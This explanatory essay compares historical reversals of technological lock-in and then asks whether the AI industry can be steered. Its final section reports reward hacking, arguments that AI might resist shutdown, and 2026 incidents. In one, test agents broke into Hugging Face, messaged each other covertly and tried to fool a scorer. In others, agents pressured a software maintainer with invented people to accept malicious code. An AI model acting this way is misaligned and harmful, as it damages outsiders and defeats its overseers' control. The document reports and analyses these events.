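The first American railways served local needs, and each line's chief engineer chose its gauge. Builders used four gauges in the 1830s and added three wider ones in the 1840s, according to *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019). New lines usually copied their neighbours, and by the Civil War the United States had nine regions with different gauges.

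In the 1850s, wherever two American railway gauges met, workers had to move freight between trains by hand, which delayed it by a day. Railways later used steam hoists to lift each car and change the wheeled frame beneath it. This was faster but required yards full of spare frames, and cars on mismatched frames had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. By the early 1880s, most of the United States had converted to the standard gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but most Southern lines still used 5 feet.

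A Southern railway had little reason to convert alone. Converting even a line on the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other. But most of the large Southern railways belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which had been fixing freight prices since 1875. Its members decided in July 1885 to convert together, and the following February they committed to a date.

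Rail traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May 1886. Over the next two days, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the standard for trains to run through. The conversion cost at least $1.2 million by Gross's estimate, or about $31 million in today's money. One railway spent about 1.6 times as much on converting as the breaks in gauge had directly cost it the previous year, so it could expect to recover the money in less than two years.

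Gross studied how the conversion affected traffic, using the cartel's records for 52 routes from northern ports to southern cities. He compared railways with steamships, which had avoided the breaks in gauge. Changing trains had added about the same cost to every journey, so he expected the conversion to matter most on short routes. The railways' share of traffic rose from 40 to 56 per cent on the shorter routes but did not change significantly on the longer ones. He estimated that on the shortest route, about 500 miles, rail traffic rose by half and steamship traffic fell by 30 per cent.

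Total freight grew no faster on short routes than on long ones, and the cartel left nearly all its prices unchanged. Shippers got better rail service, but the railways kept the savings. The comparison could have missed growth that was equal on all routes. The records end in 1890, so some benefits may have come later.

Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion possible by giving the railways a place to agree and keeping prices high enough to recover the cost. This is a convincing explanation of how the change could happen over two days. But other regions had already converted, and two major lines between the Midwest and the South had done so in 1881 and 1885 without belonging to the cartel. The South would probably have adopted the standard gauge anyway, though more slowly.

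### Sweden changes sides

Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although people in Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent of voters chose to stay on the left, but Parliament decided in 1963 to switch to the right anyway. The number of cars was growing quickly, so waiting would have made the change more expensive.

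At 4:50 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, the few vehicles allowed on the roads stopped, moved carefully to the right-hand side, and waited until 5:00 before driving on. Workers changed about 360,000 road signs. Bus companies needed vehicles with doors on the other side, so they bought about 1,000 new buses and converted around 8,000 old ones. Several cities gave up their trams.

The change cost about 630 million kronor, or roughly $120 million at the time. The government helped pay for it with a special tax on vehicles and compensated bus operators for converting their buses. Accidents fell at first, probably because drivers were unusually careful, and returned to their earlier level within about two years.

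### Phasing out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they were stable and did not burn. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. *Social Control of Technological Risks* classes this as an especially hard kind of problem. The evidence for a newly discovered way of causing harm is uncertain at first, and companies that already sell the product have a reason to dispute it.

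In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, when the world was producing about a million tonnes of CFCs a year, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty originally required richer countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence and the substitutes improved, governments replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996, with a few exemptions, and gave developing countries until 2010. Governments could correct the treaty as they learned more, much as Collingridge recommended for technologies.

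The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, so membership became more valuable as more countries signed. Richer countries set up a fund that has paid developing ones more than $4 billion towards the cost of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated the worldwide cost up to 2060 at $235 billion and the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, not counting the lives saved.

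Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040. But one group of replacements, the hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too. Emissions of one banned CFC also rose again after 2012. Researchers were able to trace much of the increase to eastern China because stations around the world were still measuring the air.

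### The Embarcadero Freeway

In 1959, California opened the Embarcadero Freeway, a double-decker road along San Francisco's waterfront that was meant to be part of a link between the Bay Bridge and the Golden Gate Bridge. That same year, the city's Board of Supervisors rejected most of the other planned freeways, so the road ended after little more than a mile. Many residents hated it for cutting the city off from the bay, but in 1986 voters turned down a plan to demolish it.

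The Loma Prieta earthquake of 17 October 1989 damaged San Francisco's Embarcadero Freeway and forced the state to close it. More than 60,000 vehicles a day had used it, but drivers found other routes or took public transport, and the lasting gridlock some had feared did not occur. In 1990 the city's supervisors voted six to five to demolish the freeway, and demolition began the next year. The city finished a boulevard with streetcar tracks in its place in 2000. Commonly cited figures are about $50 million for the boulevard and $70 million for repairing the freeway, although estimates differ in what they include.

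Chinatown merchants had relied on the freeway to bring customers and campaigned to keep it. Their anger helped defeat Mayor Art Agnos, who had supported demolition, in the 1991 election. The subway that Chinatown's leaders sought as a replacement did not open until 2022.

### What happens after momentum

Each of these four changes replaced part of a large technical system without shutting down the whole. Railroads in the South changed their track gauge, Sweden changed the side of the road people drove on, refrigerator makers changed the refrigerant, and San Francisco replaced a short stretch of road. People in these places kept using trains, cars and refrigerators.

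Sovacool and colleagues call this kind of adaptation *reconfiguration*, one of three phases they add to the end of Hughes's sequence. The system changes, but much the same people stay in control. Its managers may connect it to other systems, adopt parts from outside, or drop customers who bring in little profit, as British utilities did after their networks expanded.

In *contestation*, other people challenge that control. Sometimes the challenge develops slowly. South Africa's state electricity company, Eskom, supplied almost all of the country's electricity until the government began buying power from independent producers. By 2018 the government had contracted for more than 5,000 megawatts from 77 projects, and Eskom was delaying the agreements. At other times the challenge comes with a sudden crisis. After a broken rail caused a fatal derailment at Hatfield, England, in October 2000,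 inspectors found up to 3,400 sites with cracked rails in about six weeks. The accident led to a reorganisation of the railway's finances and management, but the network survived.

The last phase is *decline*. In 1914, streetcars provided all the public transport in American cities. By 1937, only 4 per cent of the cities with public transport relied on streetcars alone, while half had only buses. British coal declined over a much longer period. Clean-air laws, imported oil, natural gas and hostile governments all contributed. Production fell from 44 million tonnes in 1995 to 9 million in 2015, and Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

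Sovacool and colleagues conclude that established systems rarely decline completely. The phases they use are helpful for describing how systems change, but not for predicting what a particular system will do. A system can skip phases, return to earlier ones or move back and forth between reconfiguration and contestation, so almost any history would fit.

### What made change possible?

The four reversals had different advantages:

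| | Southern railways | Sweden | CFCs | Embarcadero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Standard gauge | Driving on the right | Incomplete at first | Other streets and transit |
| Decision-makers | Cartel members | Parliament | Many governments, few large producers | City and state |
| Common date | Yes | Yes | Staged deadlines | Not needed |
| Adapters | Changing wheel frames | None for mixed traffic | Interim chemicals | Not needed |
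| Compensation | None from government | For bus operators | For developing countries | Little |
| Shock | None | None | Antarctic ozone loss | Earthquake |

An entrenched system can sometimes be changed before a finished substitute exists. Many uses of CFCs had no ready replacement in 1987, but the treaty gave chemical companies a reason to develop one. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell the new chemicals too. Change was slower where substitutes remained poor. The treaty also covers methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. Richer countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but some American strawberry growers had exemptions until 2016.

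American streetcars declined although no small group of people decided to replace them. A passenger who bought a car could benefit immediately, whatever other passengers did. Having many participants is a greater obstacle when each needs the others to switch too, which is one reason IPv6 has spread slowly. Fossil fuels also have far more producers and users than CFCs did, which helps explain why carbon lock-in is harder to escape than dependence on CFCs was.

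A common date matters most when the old and new arrangements cannot operate together. Sweden could not have let lorries switch sides of the road a month after cars. Refrigerators containing different chemicals can operate side by side, so the Montreal Protocol could set separate deadlines for different countries and substances.

A reversal can succeed without an adapter. Sweden switched the side of the road it drove on, although no adapter could have let people drive safely on both sides. Where adapters do exist, they can help or delay change. Relays between the old and new protocols eased the ARPANET's move to TCP/IP, but the Southern railways' hoists made it cheaper to keep a separate gauge.

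Compensation can reduce opposition, but Southern steamship companies received no government compensation when they lost traffic, and San Francisco demolished its freeway despite the merchants' objections. In both cases the losers were too weak to prevent the change, though Agnos's defeat suggests that politicians have good reason to worry about them.

Sweden and the Southern railways changed their systems without a disaster, and a disaster doesn't guarantee that a system will be removed. The 1989 earthquake also destroyed much of the Cypress Freeway in Oakland, where 42 people died, but California rebuilt it on a different route. The earthquake helped San Francisco remove its freeway mainly by closing it, which let people see how the city worked without the road and meant that keeping it would also cost money.

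In each reversal, somebody could commit enough participants to move together. The streetcars' passengers did not need such a commitment because they gained by leaving individually. Commitment is the closest the cases come to a common requirement, but the need for it follows almost directly from the definition of lock-in, so it is weak evidence for a general theory of reversals.

All four cases were also chosen after they were known to have succeeded, so they cannot show how often attempts fail. A 1975 law in the United States encouraged metric units but made conversion voluntary and set no deadline, and President Reagan closed down the board responsible in 1982. That failure fits the comparison well, but Britain's decision to keep driving on the left fits less well. Its Parliament had as much power as Sweden's to order drivers to change sides, but the government considered the change in the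 late 1960s and decided it would be too expensive.

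## Is the AI industry becoming hard to steer?

The AI industry is still young, so by Collingridge's reasoning it should be easy to change. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made AI chatbots popular, in November 2022. But companies have already invested enormous sums in AI, and other businesses are beginning to rely on it.

The AI industry includes the companies that develop models, the firms that supply their chips and data centres, and the customers who build on the models. It could become hard to steer even if no model had aims of its own.

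### Data centres, debt and power

AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Their plans for the whole of 2026 also grew during the year:

| | January forecast ($ billion) | October forecast ($ billion) |
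|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | at least 140 (estimate) | 170 |

The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend over $1.5 trillion on capital investment in 2027, 60 per cent more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds delivery warehouses.

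Contracts lock a company in more than a large budget does, because the company can cut its budget the next year. At the end of September, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The total is more than five times what Alphabet plans to invest this year, though some of it may be unrelated to AI.

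Debt can also commit a company to its plans. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. They owe the interest whether or not customers come, so they have the same reason as Samuel Insull to find new uses for idle equipment. But borrowing also gives lenders a way to slow the industry. LaC News24 cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could run about $163 billion short of cash in 2027, a gap that lenders would have to be willing to cover.

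Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than dams and railways. About 75 per cent of Microsoft's capital spending now goes on short-lived assets such as chips, up from 50 per cent a year earlier, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Suppose a company invests $100 billion, half in chips that last five years and half in buildings that last twenty-five. After five years the chips are worthless and the buildings have lost a fifth of their value, so $40 billion is left. If three quarters had gone on chips, only $20 billion would be left. The company then has to decide again whether to buy chips.

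The industry's equipment therefore constrains it less than a coal-fired power station, the usual example of carbon lock-in, constrains its owner. Oracle has already said that its capital spending will peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

The power supply for AI data centres will last longer than their chips. Oracle plans to add 7 gigawatts of data centre capacity over the next few years and to have more than 10 by the end of its 2028 financial year, enough power for about 7.5 million American homes. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that data centres worldwide could need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, compared with about 60 in 2023. More efficient computing may not reduce this demand. Meta found that its electricity use for AI kept rising as its systems became more efficient, because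 cheaper computing encouraged new uses.

If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the owners of new power stations would look for other customers, as the government did at Muscle Shoals. They could sell the electricity to factories or homes, so the power stations would outlast the AI boom without keeping it going.

Another, simpler explanation for all this building is that customers are paying for it. Businesses spent $167.7 billion on cloud computing in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier, and AI services made up about a third of the market, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3*. Some of the customers are AI developers that the cloud companies have invested in, so the figures may overstate independent demand. But growth driven by customer demand does not by itself mean that the industry is locked in.

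Governments can also make companies abandon what they have already built. In 2020, American regulators blocked the Hong Kong section of an undersea cable that Google and Meta had backed. Capri (2026), in *The AI race isn’t about models, it’s about infrastructure*, reports that the companies abandoned cable they had laid on the ocean floor.

### The hardware lottery

Investment also influences researchers' choices about which kinds of AI to pursue. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term *hardware lottery* for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

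By the late 1980s, researchers knew how to train neural networks, the method behind today's AI models, but ordinary processors were too slow for large ones. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at the arithmetic used in neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used about 1,000 computers to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, researchers at Stanford could train one of the same size on three machines with graphics chips.

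The success of neural networks brought money for better graphics chips, which made the networks even more attractive. Capri estimates that Nvidia has about 85 per cent of the market for these chips. He argues that its software, CUDA, holds the industry together, because most AI developers write their programs for it and would find it expensive to switch. His article is an opinion piece and does not measure the cost of switching.

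Google now sells its own AI chips to other data centre operators, and TelecomTV reports that these sales contributed meaningfully to Google's growth. This competition could weaken Nvidia's position but not the position of neural networks, since Google designed its chips for them too. An approach that needed a very different chip would have to compete without decades of investment behind it. Nobody can say how well it would have performed with that investment, and the same is true of the rejected nuclear reactors.

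### Dependence on particular models

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, offers a useful test of when AI has become infrastructure. AI meets this test when other organisations arrange their work around it, need access to it to take part, and cannot replace it without serious disruption.

Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, thinks this is starting to happen in programming. She extends Hooker's idea to a "software engineering lottery", in which programmers' existing tools, skills and tests influence which AI systems succeed. A company might write its instructions, tests and internal guides for one AI model and train its staff to work with it. To switch to another model, it would have to redo much of this work. Schieferdecker calls the result *software production lock-in*, because the company depends on a supplier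 for its ability to make software as well as for the software it has bought.

This dependence may grow if AI produces more code than people have time to read, because they may then need AI to maintain it. Schieferdecker cites an analysis that found 484,606 problems in 304,362 AI-written changes to public software projects. Most were untidy code that could cause trouble later, and about a quarter of the problems that the researchers tracked were still in the latest version. Human programmers leave such problems too.

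In another study she cites, 82 per cent of professional developers said they now spent less time writing code. If companies stop hiring people who can write it, they will find it hard to do without AI. The survey did not measure whether anyone had lost the skill.

Schieferdecker does not measure the cost of changing models either, and AI may reduce that cost. A company could ask a new model to rewrite the tools it had built for the old one, much as Sumner used Claude to translate Bun. Many companies could become unable to work without AI but still be fairly free to choose which model they use.

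### AI's share of the laboratories' own work

The companies that develop the most capable AI models increasingly use those models to build the next ones. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. OpenAI announced in *Research Acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

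All of these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure its share of the effort, because someone still has to decide what to build and check the result.

People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. Schieferdecker cites a randomised trial in which developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. That trial used older tools. In field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and other companies, an AI assistant increased completed tasks by 26 per cent on average. Neither result shows how useful current models are inside a laboratory.

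If the laboratories' figures are roughly right, a company that stopped using AI for its own research would fall behind its competitors, though it could still go back to the old way of working. Lack of time may be a more serious obstacle to steering the industry. Schieferdecker warns that AI can produce software faster than people can check it, and faster research would also leave governments less time to discover a problem before the next model arrived.

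### Models that learn from people who learned from models

AI might also influence what people want from it. Language models learn from human writing and from users' reactions, and people then learn from the models' answers. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could entrench false beliefs in a whole population.

In one mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity, such as the temperature of a lake. Each person takes readings and tells an AI system what they believe. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their opinions. They therefore count the same readings twice, become more confident, and pass that extra confidence back to the AI.

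The outcome depends on how much the AI and the people trust each other. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's belief, where a weight of 1 means counting the other's belief as much as one's own. Confidence that passes from the AI to *n* people and back is multiplied by *n* × λ₁ × λ₂.

Qiu and colleagues proved that the group reaches the truth if the product of the number of people and the two weights is 1 or less, and never does if it is greater. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, so the echo fades. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the echo grows almost sevenfold in ten trips and about 14,000-fold in fifty. New readings then arrive too slowly to correct it, so the errors in the first few readings determine what everyone ends up believing.

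Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition because a large number of users makes it easy to meet. But that assumes the weight the AI gives each person stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI averages their views instead, each of 100 people gets a weight of 0.01, and the product is λ₂. Lock-in then occurs only if people trust the AI more than their own evidence. They acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

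They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert that read all their opinions and summarised them. On each of four topics, the group moved towards one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the same model played every part and the simulation introduced no new facts that could have changed their opinions.

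The real-world data came from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. This variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. A slow change in public opinion would be unlikely to bend the trend on exactly those dates.

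The evidence was less clear for individual users. Among the most active 1 per cent, the estimated effect of new versions was negative on all six measures of variety but statistically significant on only two. Qiu and colleagues were not sure why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different questions, and the data do not show that it had learned its views from earlier users. The loop is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it has locked a population into a false belief.

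### Can the companies stop?

Several laboratories have said that they cannot safely slow down alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In July, industry employees wrote a letter asking for help to "deliberately pace" development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

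All three are evidence of competition. Anthropic's new policy implies that a company can pause when it is well ahead, but that if its rivals are close, they will build the same thing anyway and take its customers. Schön and colleagues describe the same pressure on companies that would like to study environmental harm before releasing a product. This fits the definition of lock-in, because each company may lose by slowing down alone even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. But Anthropic may still have been able to stop, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to blame its competitors.

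Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the laboratories, agreement within the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators could help each company check that its rivals were keeping an agreement, though they do not slow progress by themselves.

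The second step is harder. The Southern railways could coordinate through their cartel, but AI companies that agreed to slow down might break competition law. Not every company wanted an agreement, either. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns without one.

Governments could order everyone to slow down together, but they are competing too. Schön and colleagues quote an American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, has called AI a strategic technology. The AI industry mostly lacks the conditions that helped earlier reversals, such as a common date and someone able to commit the participants.

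AI companies did pause some of their work in 2026. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involved software tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

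OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

These decisions are good evidence against technical irreversibility. Training a large model requires thousands of chips and a steady supply of electricity, and the company in charge can stop using them. The companies also accepted some commercial cost, because their rivals could keep working.

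These cases are much weaker evidence that companies can resist competitive pressure. The August pauses lasted only weeks and covered part of each company's work. The companies acted after their own systems had caused trouble. Shelving a release also leaves a company free to keep developing the model or its successor. Nobody has tested whether a leading laboratory would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

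Technical irreversibility is a bigger problem for models that companies have already released. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies, just as Robert Morris could not recall his worm. Withdrawing a model that runs only in the company's own data centres is technically easy, but doing so becomes more disruptive as more customers depend on the model.

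### Does talk of inevitability make AI inevitable?

Altman wrote in 2021 that the coming technological future was "unstoppable". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the reasoning behind such claims, focusing on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or surpass people across a range of tasks. It argues that confidence in AGI's arrival rests partly on beliefs about history that technical experts are no better placed to judge than anyone else.

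One of these beliefs is that technology as a whole improves exponentially. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that each technology eventually slows down but that a faster one replaces it. His critic Theodore Modis thinks that overall progress will level off too. Exponential growth and growth that later levels off look alike at first, so past data cannot easily settle the argument. Modis's method has also failed. He expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but it has reached about 92 per cent in the United States.

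Fisher and Severini worry mainly that believing AGI is inevitable can make it so. Companies and governments that expect AGI to arrive, and to give whoever builds it first an enormous advantage, will spend heavily to be first, which makes AGI more likely. Similarly, a student who learned QWERTY in 1890 because she expected employers to use it gave employers more reason to use it. This account of the AI race is plausible, but Fisher and Severini did not measure how much of the spending comes from the belief.

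Claims of inevitability can also serve the people who make them. Schön and colleagues argue that large technology companies present AI as an essential and inevitable answer to problems such as climate change, while playing down its environmental costs. They add that the companies' influence weakens regulation, and cite the European Union's AI Act, which lost some proposed environmental rules in the final negotiations. Melman's complaint about the arms industry applies here too, because an executive who calls a new data centre inevitable does not have to explain why his company chose to build it.

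The reply is that competitive pressure exists regardless of how people talk about it. A software company whose rival starts using a better AI model may lose customers even if its managers think AGI is a fantasy. The growth in cloud revenue suggests that many businesses are buying AI for what it can do now, and that demand would remain even if executives talked about AI differently.

The two arguments apply to different parts of the spending. Current demand is enough to justify a data centre that serves today's customers. Beliefs about AI's future matter more when companies borrow to build for demand that does not yet exist, or hurry to build AGI first. If one laboratory changed its mind, the race would not end because its rivals would continue, but it could slow sharply if investors changed their minds.

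People accuse both sides of self-interest, so these accusations do not settle the question. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who claims that some executives warn about AI because they would profit from rules that kept out new competitors. Readers could suspect the same motive behind Amodei's essay. But whatever the companies' motives, their pauses in 2026 are evidence against the strong claim that nobody can stop AI.

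## Do AI systems act on goals their makers did not give them?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. OpenAI was testing these agents and had not asked them to attack Hugging Face. When something blocked the agents, they looked for another route, which Knight Capital's trading program did not do. People usually explain such behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

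The source of the goal is less clear. The agents may have been pursuing the task OpenAI gave them by means it had not allowed, or training may have given them aims that nobody intended. Mistakes in the test's design may also explain much of what they did.

### Scores and intentions

Programmers do not write a list of goals into a modern AI model. Much of its behaviour comes from *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many exercises, and a grader, usually another program, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely.

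Suppose a company tests two versions of a model on the same 100 programming exercises, five of which contain a mistake that makes them impossible to solve honestly. Each version solves 60 of the other 95. The honest version fails the five faulty exercises and scores 60, while the cheating version copies the expected answers and scores 65. Training that rewards the score will favour cheating, although the company wanted a model that writes good programs. If 22 exercises in every hundred are impossible in a later test, the model will have 22 chances to gain a point by cheating instead of five.

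In 2016, OpenAI described an example of what engineers call *reward hacking*. A program had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program drove in circles, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without finishing the race.

A model can also learn to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same score during training, so no one could tell from the score which of the two the program had learned to pursue.

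In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learned strategy from war games and won on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener assumed that people at least know which purpose they have put in. People who train a model with reinforcement learning know which score they rewarded, but they have to infer the model's purpose from what it does.

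### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable machine would seek some things whatever its final goal. A robot built only to play chess could win more games if it stayed switched on and had more computing power. It would have a reason to resist being turned off and to acquire more computers, though nobody had given it either aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that many different machines would pursue self-preservation, resources and better technology because these are useful for a wide range of final goals.

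A simple calculation shows why a machine might avoid being switched off even if its makers never gave it that goal. Suppose it can either allow itself to be switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, the top-ranked outcome will require staying on nine times in ten.

The calculation assumes that the machine's goals depend on what happens after the decision. A program whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet by noon has no reason to keep running in the afternoon. Bostrom recognised this and based his argument for self-preservation on goals that concern the future. The engineer Eric Drexler objected in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI does not need lasting goals to be useful. A company could use separate systems for many limited tasks, each of which ends when it delivers its result.

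In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to work out what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. It would tend to keep its options open and preserve its desires, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources.

These objections weaken the argument as a prediction about all advanced AI, but they do not refute it, because even a limited task can make resources useful while it lasts. An agent that spends several days on a test has time to look for passwords or extra computers that might help it pass.

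### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data (the "flag") as proof. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it meant to keep the agents away from the internet and each other. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* calls the agents' later actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

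METR, which evaluates AI models, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

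METR concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the scorer, the program that marked their work, operated than in the answers to the test. Early reports had assumed they wanted the answers, and Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers that would let them pass. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and within hours the group had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into the targets. But the agents expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

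METR's finding rests partly on the reasoning that 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or the records of other attempts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. METR sorted these motives using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two AI models involved in the attack, and did not have time to check the results carefully. So the evidence favours METR's account, but many agents probably had both motives.

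The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One continued anyway, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none of those agents alerted anyone.

Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help others, by running experiments that were likely to crash their session or ruin their task but might produce results useful to the group. This behavior does not fit well with Omohundro's example of a chess robot, which would protect itself in order to win. The agents' search for resources fits his argument better, since 66 of the 100 showed an interest in obtaining passwords or shared computing.

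OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a good score. Another agent had to give an online post a particular time, although the website offered no way to set one. It took control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack.

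The habit of helping other agents may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an approved tool, and thinks they extended this behavior to unapproved channels.

### Tests by AISI and Anthropic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

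In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents did not break out of AISI's test environment, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

AISI's instructions did not forbid deceiving people or directing actions at outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to succeed legitimately. The evidence was mixed on whether the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people, and AISI could not establish when they did.

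Anthropic began checking its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, its Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left them with internet access.

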